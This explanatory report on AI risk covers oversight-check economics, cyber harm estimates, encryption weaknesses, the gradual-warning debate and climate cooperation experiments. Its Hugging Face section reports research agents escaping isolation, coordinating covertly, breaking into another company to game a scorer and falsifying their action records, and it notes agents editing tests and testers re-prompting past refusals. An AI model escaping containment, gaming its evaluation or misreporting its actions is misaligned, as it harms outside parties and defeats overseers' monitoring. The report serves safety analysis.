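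Operators have reason to keep checking for longer if checks are cheaper. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting people review a batch of related actions together, with a second reviewer for important ones. If batching cut the cost of a check from $5 to $1 per task, checking would be worth the money until the error rate fell to 0.5 percent. Shah and colleagues expect people to need AI systems to help them supervise very capable AI. Automated checks could lower that threshold much further if the AI reviewer did not make the same mistakes as the AI it was checking.

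The operator's rule is most misleading when severe losses are rare. Suppose most errors cost $200, but one in 10,000 costs $5 million. The rare disasters add $500 to the average loss per error, so checking is worth the money until the error rate falls to about 0.7 percent. After 1,000 errors, an operator has only about a 10 percent chance of having seen a disaster. An operator that hasn't seen one is likely to think it can safely stop checking at 2.5 percent. People may also be badly prepared for a disaster, because automation leaves them with little practice handling rare events.

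An operator that stops all checks also loses its best measure of the error rate. Checking a random 5 percent of tasks would cost $250 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $5,000 for checking them all. At an error rate of 2 percent, thorough checks of those 50 tasks would find one error on average. If an update to the model raised the rate to 10 percent, they would find about five.

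## When a jump in capability leaves harm unchanged or delays it

An AI can gain a skill abruptly without making attacks much more common or more damaging. There are four main reasons:

- Nobody can turn the skill into harm.
- Attackers still fail at some other step.
- Few people have access to the AI.
- Defenders gain as much as attackers do.

Some of these protections only postpone the harm. If a developer releases a restricted model to everyone, or a rival publishes one that is just as good, risk can rise steeply even though the best AI systems have not improved.

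### Bottlenecks and defence

A difficult step elsewhere in an attack limits the absolute rise in risk more than the relative rise. Suppose an attack needs a plan and a difficult piece of practical work, and the practical work succeeds 1 percent of the time. If AI raises the success rate for planning from 20 to 90 percent, the whole attack's success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.9 percent. Nearly all attempts still fail, but successes become 4.5 times as frequent. That increase could matter a great deal for an attack that might kill thousands of people, though it hardly matters for a small fraud. The relative gain is small only if attackers could already plan well. For example, raising the success rate for planning from 95 to 100 percent increases the whole attack's success rate by about a twentieth.

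Anterola and colleagues expect a bottleneck of this kind in biological attacks, where several later stages require materials, equipment and manual skill. They also warn that analysts can underestimate the risk if they consider only one way past a bottleneck.

Defenders can cancel out a gain in attackers' skill, most clearly when both sides use AI to look for flaws in the same software. Roughly:

flaws exploited = flaws found × share that attackers exploit before anyone fixes them

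If AI raises the number of flaws found from 100 to 1,000, but faster repairs cut the share exploited from 20 to 2 percent, attackers still exploit 20 flaws. In early November, Martin reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a patch protects only those who install it, and according to the NCSC, even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have one.

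Defenders also cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September, as Martin reported, that attackers get a clear signal when an attack works and lose little when it fails. Defenders often have no clear test of success, and a bad repair can bring down the system they are protecting, so a person has to weigh each action. The NCSC still expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. Both views could be right if defenders need time and money to use that advantage, but they give little reason to assume that defence kept pace in 2026.

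### Mathematical proofs and weaknesses in cryptography

Mathematics provides the clearest examples of capability gains with no direct route to harm. "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, discusses an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released that month. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (December 2026).

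Criminals have no obvious use for either result, so the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm is zero. A higher probability of success therefore leaves expected harm unchanged.

The same skill can be dangerous when applied to other problems. Much of the encryption that protects messages and payments would fail if someone found a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems, and an AI that discovers new mathematics might find one.

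On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had already told the US government.

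Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said on December 2 that the findings posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The British prime minister's office said the risk might be serious but was neither imminent nor pervasive (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

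In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the agencies' joint statement. The two statements need not conflict, because a serious weakness can still be hard to exploit this year. The NSA was also addressing the operators of classified and military networks, who may have to keep secrets for decades. But outsiders can't check either judgement while the affected algorithms remain secret.

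Days earlier, Anthropic had published a separate result about lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption standards that should withstand quantum computers. The company said the result had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the research and remained confident in its new standards. The result is another advance in mathematical skill that has not yet led to any known harm.

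Weaknesses in current cryptography could cause harm later by exposing messages that people are sending now. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Suppose a government sends a file that must stay secret for ten years, and an adversary copies it. If the adversary learns to break the encryption in three years, the file is exposed for the remaining seven, even if the government has switched to better encryption in the meantime.

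The harm also depends on whether organisations replace the vulnerable cryptography before an attacker finds the same weaknesses. Two companies found them separately, so a third with a similar model might too. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect attacks to improve. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. A US executive order from June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. If a hostile laboratory rediscovered the weaknesses in 2028, the two companies would be prepared, but an agency that waited until its deadline could be exposed for years.

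### One model under five release conditions

Anterola and colleagues have tried to put numbers on the effect of restricting access. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide that total among ten types of attack, then estimate how many attempts AI would add and how often those would succeed. Apart from the $500 billion and one success rate from a cyber range, the figures are their own illustrative assumptions or follow from them. For each type of attack:

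added harm = access multiplier × existing attempts × percentage increase in attempts × success rate of the added attempts × harm per success

For phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing their passwords, Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million existing attempts a year. AI adds 20 percent, or 16 million, of which 12 percent succeed and cost $10,000 each. With a multiplier of 1, the added harm is $19.2 billion. For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, AI adds 5,000 attempts to the existing 50,000. If 60 percent of those added attempts succeed and each success causes $4 million in harm, that adds $12 billion. The 60 percent figure is Claude Mythos Preview's completion rate on AISI's 32-step range.

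Across all ten types of attack, a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year in harm. The table shows the effect of changing only access.

| Release condition | Multiplier for the least skilled attackers | Multiplier for state-level attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
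| Public, with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Public | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |

Anterola and colleagues break the multiplier down further:

access multiplier = share of attackers with access × share of the model's ability they can use × relative speed of use × chance of escaping detection + leaks

They assume that vetting fails to stop only 1 percent of the least skilled attackers but nearly all state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. Open weights have a multiplier above 1 because users can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools.

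In this calculation, a jump in capability from no completions of the range to six in ten raises the added harm from a public model by only 36 percent. A public model that never completes the range already adds $49.9 billion in harm a year, mostly through phishing, fraud and common malware, and Anterola and colleagues assume that AI's contribution to those attacks does not depend on its success on the range. By contrast, publishing the weights of a model that only vetted customers had been able to use would raise the added harm more than 400-fold without any change in the model's ability.

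This contrast follows from the assumptions and is not an observation. Some of the assumptions could make the total too high, and others could make it too low:

- A real company may be harder to attack than the range. When Anterola and colleagues multiply separate estimates for each stage of an attack on a large company, the success rate is 8.4 percent instead of 60. Using that rate would reduce the total to about $52 billion.
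- They count only added attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50 to 60 percent, it would add another $20 billion.
- They leave out defensive uses of AI. If those cancelled half of the added harm from the two least sophisticated groups of attackers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

The estimate for vetted access is especially fragile. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a threshold of $1 billion a year, but the California law they take that figure from applies it to a single incident. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public release. Vetting achieves that under their assumptions, but if the true multipliers were ten times as large as they assume, the added harm would be $3.2 billion. They therefore treat the required reduction as something for auditors to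 test.

The same figures give an estimate of the value of delay. Suppose only vetted customers have the model at first, and someone later publishes an open-weight model of equal ability. The added harm in the first year is about $57 billion if the open model appears after seven months and $91 billion if it appears after four. The risk curve jumps when the open model appears, although the best available capability has not changed. In practice, attackers would take time to adopt the new model, so risk would rise steeply rather than jump.

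### How far open models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability. People can use closed models only through a service the developer controls. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the 32-step range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the range weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of that kind. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

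Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-budget attempt at the range cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for either version of Opus. Its estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model, was $1.19. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back.

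### Attacks after the April jump

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, but reports of attacks changed much later.

| Date in 2026 | Development |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic and OpenAI release Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 |
| June | The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warns that AI could transform cyberattacks and defence within months |
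| September 22 | Software makers have been issuing patches at record rates, but there has been no comparable rise in attacks |
| October | Attackers compromise the European Commission, reportedly using Artex, an AI hacking framework |
| November 3 | Experts have still seen no rise in exploitation to match the discovery of flaws |
| November 24 | The NCSC reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
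| December 1 | The NCSC warns of a further step in capability after two models solve AISI's hardest range |

Artex is a program that lets an AI carry out an attack with little human help. Security testers originally used such programs to check their own organisations' defences. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. The NCSC found that these programs work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They are easy to detect, although future versions may be stealthier.

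### Whether open models explain the timing

Anthropic released Mythos Preview on April 7. If an open model had matched it four to seven months later, attackers would have gained that ability between August 7 and November 7. A rise that began in September is consistent with this, but the test is weak because a rise equally likely to start on any day between April 7 and the NCSC's report on November 24 would have had a 40 percent chance of starting in that window.

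The open models AISI tested had also not caught up with the April models. GLM-5.2 was comparable to closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would soon match the April jump. The DoGNAVY-Exploit system, running the newer GLM-5.3, exploited a larger share of known vulnerabilities than GPT-5.5. But that doesn't show that attackers had anything similar in September, or that GLM-5.3 could complete a whole attack as well as GPT-5.5 could.

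Attackers may instead have been using older capabilities that had become cheap. In that case, attacks rose about seven to ten months after the first closed models gained those capabilities. Open models took four to seven months to catch up, and attackers took roughly another three to put them to use. An earlier NCSC assessment had forecast that the spread of AI tools would enable more states and other groups to break into networks.

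Other explanations fit the timing too. The NCSC blamed both cheap open models and illegally resold access to AI services. Resellers can offer a closed model soon after its release, so that route does not depend on open models catching up. The NCSC did not publish how many attackers used each route. The spread of the frameworks could also have caused the rise, even if the available models had not changed.

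The weaknesses that attackers exploited were also old, and the NCSC found that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". Attackers therefore probably did not need the skills that appeared in April, and much of the harm depended on years of neglected maintenance. Organisations that had kept their systems up to date would have suffered less damage from a similar improvement in AI.

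It is unclear how much the total number of attacks rose, because the November 3 statement concerned exploitation in general and the one three weeks later concerned attacks that used AI. If existing criminals switched to AI without attacking more often or more successfully, the number of AI-assisted attacks would rise while total harm stayed the same. Because the frameworks are easy to detect, attacks that use them may also be overrepresented in the reports. Victims may take weeks to discover an attack, which could explain why a rise that began in September was not apparent until late November.

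The evidence fits the spread of cheap models and tools better than a delayed effect of the April jump. To tell the explanations apart, investigators would need to record which model and framework attackers used in each incident. Attacks should increase after new open releases if open models are the main cause, and soon after closed releases if resold access matters more.

The models that solved AISI's hardest range offer a clearer test. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC called that result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. AISI tested one of the models, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. If the four-to-seven-month lag still holds, comparable open models should appear between about March and June 2027. If AI-assisted attacks on well-maintained networks rose soon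 afterwards, that would be much stronger evidence of delayed diffusion, because neglected old weaknesses could not easily explain the rise.

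## Whether gradual progress gives enough warning

When harm lags behind capability, people can prepare, but only if they notice what is coming. Researchers have long disagreed about whether gradual AI progress will provide enough warning. The first serious test of that question came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

### Why gradual progress might bring warnings

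The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a valuable technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself, so someone builds the worse version first. By the same reasoning, AI that is bad at deceiving its developers should appear before AI that is good at it. Matthew Barnett, who also expects continuous progress, adds that developers could deal with misbehaving systems as they arise, using monitoring AIs only slightly weaker than the systems they watch.

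In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit gives the example of developers who test a model for deception throughout its training. If its ability grows continuously, the model cannot go from very bad at deception to defeating everyone in a single training step. The developers would see the model getting better at deception and could slow down or stop. They would also have more than one try at a solution, because they could experiment on models whose failures people would survive.

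In a review quoted in Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes aligning AI in steps. People first align an AI slightly below human level, meaning they get it to behave as they intend. That AI then helps them align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. MacAskill calls it "misguided" to treat a gradual ramp-up as having little or no value.

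None of the writers cited here claims that gradual progress makes AI safe. Kulveit writes that "continuity does not imply safety". In a 2021 debate, Christiano said he was predicting that AI performance would grow fairly continuously, not that the risk would emerge gradually. Clara Collier, who defends gradualism against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects to the book's certainty of disaster but agrees, in a comment quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that the chance of one is unacceptably high. MacAskill, in his answer to Bensinger, puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent.

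### Why people might be caught out anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smooth curve is little help to people who don't know which point on it is dangerous. Their main example in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* is human evolution. A human brain looks much like a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger, and it reached that size gradually. Someone who measured only brain size could not have told when humans would become able to reach the moon.

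Bensinger compares gradual AI progress to giving a general one new soldier per day. The army grows smoothly, but eventually it is large enough for a coup. Loyalty tests before that day are little evidence of what the general will do afterwards, because an earlier coup would have failed. On this view, evidence from weak AI systems becomes unreliable once systems are powerful enough to take over, which is when people need it most.

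*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an older passage that compares general intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI's last missing ability might be long-term memory.

Suppose that taking over a company's computers requires five abilities, and that the chance of success is the product of their individual success rates. The chance is then zero while any one ability is missing. If the fifth ability arrives at 50 percent when the other four are also at 50 percent, the chance rises from zero to 3 percent. If it arrives at 50 percent after the other four have reached 95 percent, the chance rises from zero to 41 percent. The jump is bigger when the last ability arrives later because the others have had more time to improve.

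One reply, based on Christiano's argument, is that the missing ability will probably work poorly at first. If it succeeds 5 percent of the time, the overall chance of success rises only to 4 percent, even if the other four abilities each succeed 95 percent of the time. A delay also gives people time to study the other abilities, if they know which ones are dangerous.

### Three conditions for a useful warning

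Both sides could accept that gradual progress gives people enough warning if three conditions hold:

- The things people measure rise along with the danger.
- Systems that fail visibly, or that help with safety, come before systems that can do catastrophic harm.
- The time between the warning and the danger is longer than people need to respond.

Continuous progress does not guarantee enough warning. A commenter on Kulveit's essay imagines an AI that goes from a preschool child's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replies that developers with good oversight could still notice and stop it. The commenter thinks people would waste even two years of warning, though 30 years would be "a different game". They agree that progress in this example is continuous but disagree about how quickly people would respond.

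### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks in an isolated environment when some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main attacker was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident.

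Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own response.

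The Hugging Face breach did limited damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the AI agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a limited failure that reveals a larger danger.

### Whether the measurements tracked the danger

Test scores gave no warning of the attack, which did not improve the agents' results because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Tests of single agents would also have missed much of the danger, because the group reached several milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

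Other measurements did rise before the attack. OpenAI went back through the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that, as training went on, the agents probed the limits of their environment more often and more of them communicated without permission. This is the kind of gradual change that Kulveit expected developers to notice.

However, OpenAI plotted these trends only after the break-in, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. Before July, the same behaviour might not have stood out from everything else the agents were doing. Neither trend shows the level at which agents would start attacking other companies. METR wants investigations of such incidents to ask whether the misbehaviour emerged "suddenly or unexpectedly", according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's records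 suggest that at least the misbehaviour before the attack did not.

### Whether visible failures came first

Lesser failures came first. Cotra recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that six months earlier, a typical publicly known case involved a single agent that edited a test so that its work would pass, or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, so the warnings came from more than one company.

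The agents even resembled the unskilled deceivers in Kulveit's example. They tried to falsify the records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

But the failures grew worse very quickly. Cotra says the July incident feels more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover in which agents first take over the AI company. This is a personal impression, not a measurement, but she had read the agents' records and had expected something much milder. She thinks agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months.

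She also doubts that people will get another warning this clear. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, and she thinks they could easily have done more. Once agents can hide their misbehaviour well, a period without incidents might mean either that the safeguards work or that the agents are avoiding them.

The last-missing-ability argument partly fits the attack. Single agents could already find and exploit software weaknesses, and communicating let them combine what they found. They broke into Hugging Face three days after setting up the message board. But agents had already been communicating without permission in May, so the ability to communicate did not appear suddenly in July.

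The attack also depended on conditions that OpenAI controlled, because the company had tested the models without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. In a later evaluation, the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT service reduced the models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A system may therefore be dangerous because it lacks safeguards around the model, which developers can add without making the model less capable.

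OpenAI's later tests showed that its automatic AI review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This supports Barnett's expectation that AI can help monitor other AI. It is less relevant to MacAskill's chain of helpers, because recognising bad behaviour is easier than training a more capable model to have no tendency to misbehave.

### Whether there was time to respond

OpenAI had about six weeks between its first sighting of the behaviour and the break-in. The dates below come from OpenAI and Axios.

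| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | About 6 weeks before |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to the message board but let the evaluation continue | 14 days before |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | 6 days before |
| July 8 | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board | 3 days before |
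| July 11 | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face servers | |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to uncover the activity | 8 days after |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement | 10 days after |

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier. OpenAI had a system that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Even if that estimate is somewhat optimistic, OpenAI did not use the six weeks it had, which was long enough to extend the monitoring or isolate the agents better.

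The response after the attack was much stronger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in this training or in evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

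These changes were not only a response to the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, one of its upcoming models. This was 17 days after it disclosed its part in the attack. That was enough time for the company to tighten its own controls, but most governments could not pass a law that quickly.

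Reactions outside OpenAI's research teams were less consistent. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that a week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pushing for a quick rollout of its latest model. By August 10, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office.

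Developers cannot learn from a warning sign at another company if they never hear about it. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

The time between a warning and the danger may also shrink. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at today's pace will take one year. A warning that would have come a year ahead would then come about two and a half to four months ahead.

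### What each side would have to concede

Gradualists can point to 2026 as evidence that lesser failures come first and leave measurable traces. They would have to concede that such failures do not by themselves make anyone act, because OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and the testing still went ahead. Gradualists also have reason to be less sure that progress will stay continuous. Bensinger recalls that in 2018 Christiano put the chance of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt rise to superintelligence, at 30 percent. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI progress in mathematics, which he later lost.

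Claims that the decisive change will come without warning are harder to defend after July, because the dangerous behaviour in this case built up over weeks and AI monitors could recognise it. But Yudkowsky and Soares say thresholds matter little to their main conclusion, that superintelligence would be fatal whether it arrives quickly or slowly. Bensinger argues that extra time helps only a little if nobody understands the problem, and compares slower progress to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold.

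The break-in cannot settle that part of the dispute, because none of these agents was capable of taking over. In Bensinger's analogy, OpenAI has learned how a general behaves with a small army. He thinks safety work on today's systems is relevant but insufficient, while MacAskill sees no good case for being so confident that it will fall short. They disagree about whether solutions that work on weaker systems will keep working on much stronger ones, and evidence that capabilities grow smoothly does not resolve that disagreement.

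Although they disagree about warnings, MacAskill and Bensinger both support having the option to slow down AI development. MacAskill says this option will be "extremely valuable", and Bensinger wants governments to create it now. MacAskill nevertheless leaned towards thinking that faster progress at the time was mildly good, partly because society would recognise the danger earlier. The events of July only modestly support that idea, since OpenAI had seen the warning signs but acted decisively only after its agents had attacked someone else.

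## How the shape of the risk curve changes the incentive to cooperate

Slowing down is useful only if rivals do it together. Economists who study climate agreements have found that whether parties cooperate depends heavily on the shape of the risk curve. If harm rises abruptly at a threshold and everyone knows where it is, each party has a selfish reason to hold back as long as the others do. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, most of that reason disappears, however bad crossing it would be.

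### A game with a danger line

Suppose several parties each choose how many units of restraint to supply, such as tonnes of emissions avoided. Each unit costs its supplier c and gives every party, including the supplier, a small benefit b. If the total falls below a required amount, every party also loses D.

Without a danger line, D is zero. If c is greater than b but less than b times the number of parties, everyone gains when all the parties hold back, but each does better by leaving that to the others. This is the prisoners' dilemma, the usual economic model of climate negotiations.

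A known danger line changes the value of the last unit. If the parties have supplied exactly the required total, one that withdraws a unit saves c but loses b + D. Restraint can therefore enforce itself when:

D ≥ c − b

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) describes the threat of catastrophe as nature enforcing the agreement. But if nobody else holds back, a single party can't provide enough restraint to avoid the catastrophe and has no reason to try. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one safe and one disastrous, and the parties have to coordinate on the safe one.

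Talking helps people cooperate. Barrett discusses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which each group of six players, who started with €40 each, had to contribute a total of €120 or face a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they had left. The players could not communicate, and only five of the ten groups reached the target.

Barrett calculates that a treaty requiring €20 from each player would solve this problem. If one player refused to sign, the other five would do best to contribute €84 in total and leave the sixth to pay the remaining €36. Whether or not the sixth player paid, it could expect to end up with €4, compared with €20 if it had signed. The threat works because everyone knows exactly how much the group needs, but the five must also be able to commit to stopping at €84.

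### A line somewhere in a range

Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w. Within that range, one more unit of restraint lowers the chance of falling short by 1/w. It therefore saves its supplier D/w on average, instead of all of D. The last unit is worth supplying only if b + D/w is at least c, which means:

w ≤ D / (c − b)

In the main experiments on this question, a unit was a poker chip that cost the contributor €1, paid €0.05 to every player and helped to prevent a loss of €15 per player. Restraint could therefore be self-enforcing only if the range was no wider than 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

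Uncertainty about the size of the loss weakens the incentive to cooperate much less. If D is equally likely to be €5 or €25, a player who withdraws the last chip needed to reach a known total still expects to lose €15 to save €1.

The limit of 15.8 chips is also generous, because it assumes a range with a definite upper end that players can aim for. Barrett finds that without one, coordination normally fails when the line's location is uncertain. It makes little difference whether extreme locations are very unlikely or only fairly unlikely.

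### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that they could not spend but could lose. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and made an individual pledge, neither of which was binding.

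The cheap chips could supply at most 100, so any group that needed more had to buy expensive ones. When the required total was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. When the required total was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, nine of ten groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance. Groups still cooperated when the uncertainty was about the size of the loss.

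The groups that failed missed out on a lot of money. With a range from 100 to 200, a €1 chip was worth €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group. Each student would have gone home with €30 if everyone had bought all 20 chips, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five treatments, with 100 students in each, to find out where cooperation breaks down. The third column of the table shows the formula's result for the experiment's payoffs.

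| Required total | Width of range | Value of the last €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

The theory predicts success in the first two rows and failure in the others. In the second row, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 turned frequent success into complete failure, although the average required total stayed the same.

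The break comes where the theory predicts, which strongly supports the theory, but each row is based on only ten groups. The first and last rows also match the 2012 results so exactly that they probably come from the same students, in which case they are not a replication.

Students also used their pledges differently depending on whether they knew exactly where the line was. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, asked them why they had pledged what they did. When students knew the line, 71 percent wanted to signal what they really intended or to create trust. When they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, 66 percent wanted to get others to contribute.

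That study also added a treatment with no danger line, to represent gradual climate change. Groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when there was a line somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when everyone knew it was at 150. In theory, selfish players would have bought none when there was no line or its position was uncertain.

Groups facing an uncertain danger line therefore showed 57 percent more restraint than groups facing no line. This still gave them almost no protection, because they needed at least 100 chips. Only a quarter of the students facing the uncertain line bought any of the €1 chips. If governments behave similarly, warning them about a danger line whose position is unknown might persuade them to take cheap precautions but few expensive ones.

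### Repeated games and better information

Unlike the students in the single-round experiment, countries and companies can watch each other and respond. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), groups of six contributed over ten rounds and could see one another's choices. Every group that knew it needed €120 succeeded. Groups generally did worse when the required amount could be anything from €0 to €240, and contributions were especially low and erratic when players did not know the probabilities either. The last case is closest to AI, where there are no agreed probabilities for where any danger line lies.

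The evidence is mixed. Dannenberg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which uncertainty increased contributions, for example when players had much to gain from success or when the uncertainty was moderate.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a similar ten-round game with 240 people. Groups had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold and a 42 percent chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Wide uncertainty did far less harm than in the single-round experiments.

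Two further sets of groups received better information halfway through. Groups that learned the line was within 30 percent of $120 did no better, with a 38 percent chance of success. Groups that learned it was within 10 percent contributed significantly more in the second half and had a 61 percent chance of success. With only ten groups in each treatment, the difference between 61 and 42 percent could be due to luck.

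Even among the better-informed groups, only 20 percent contributed the $132, or $22 per member, that would have guaranteed avoiding the loss. Most contributed about $120, which left roughly an even chance of disaster.

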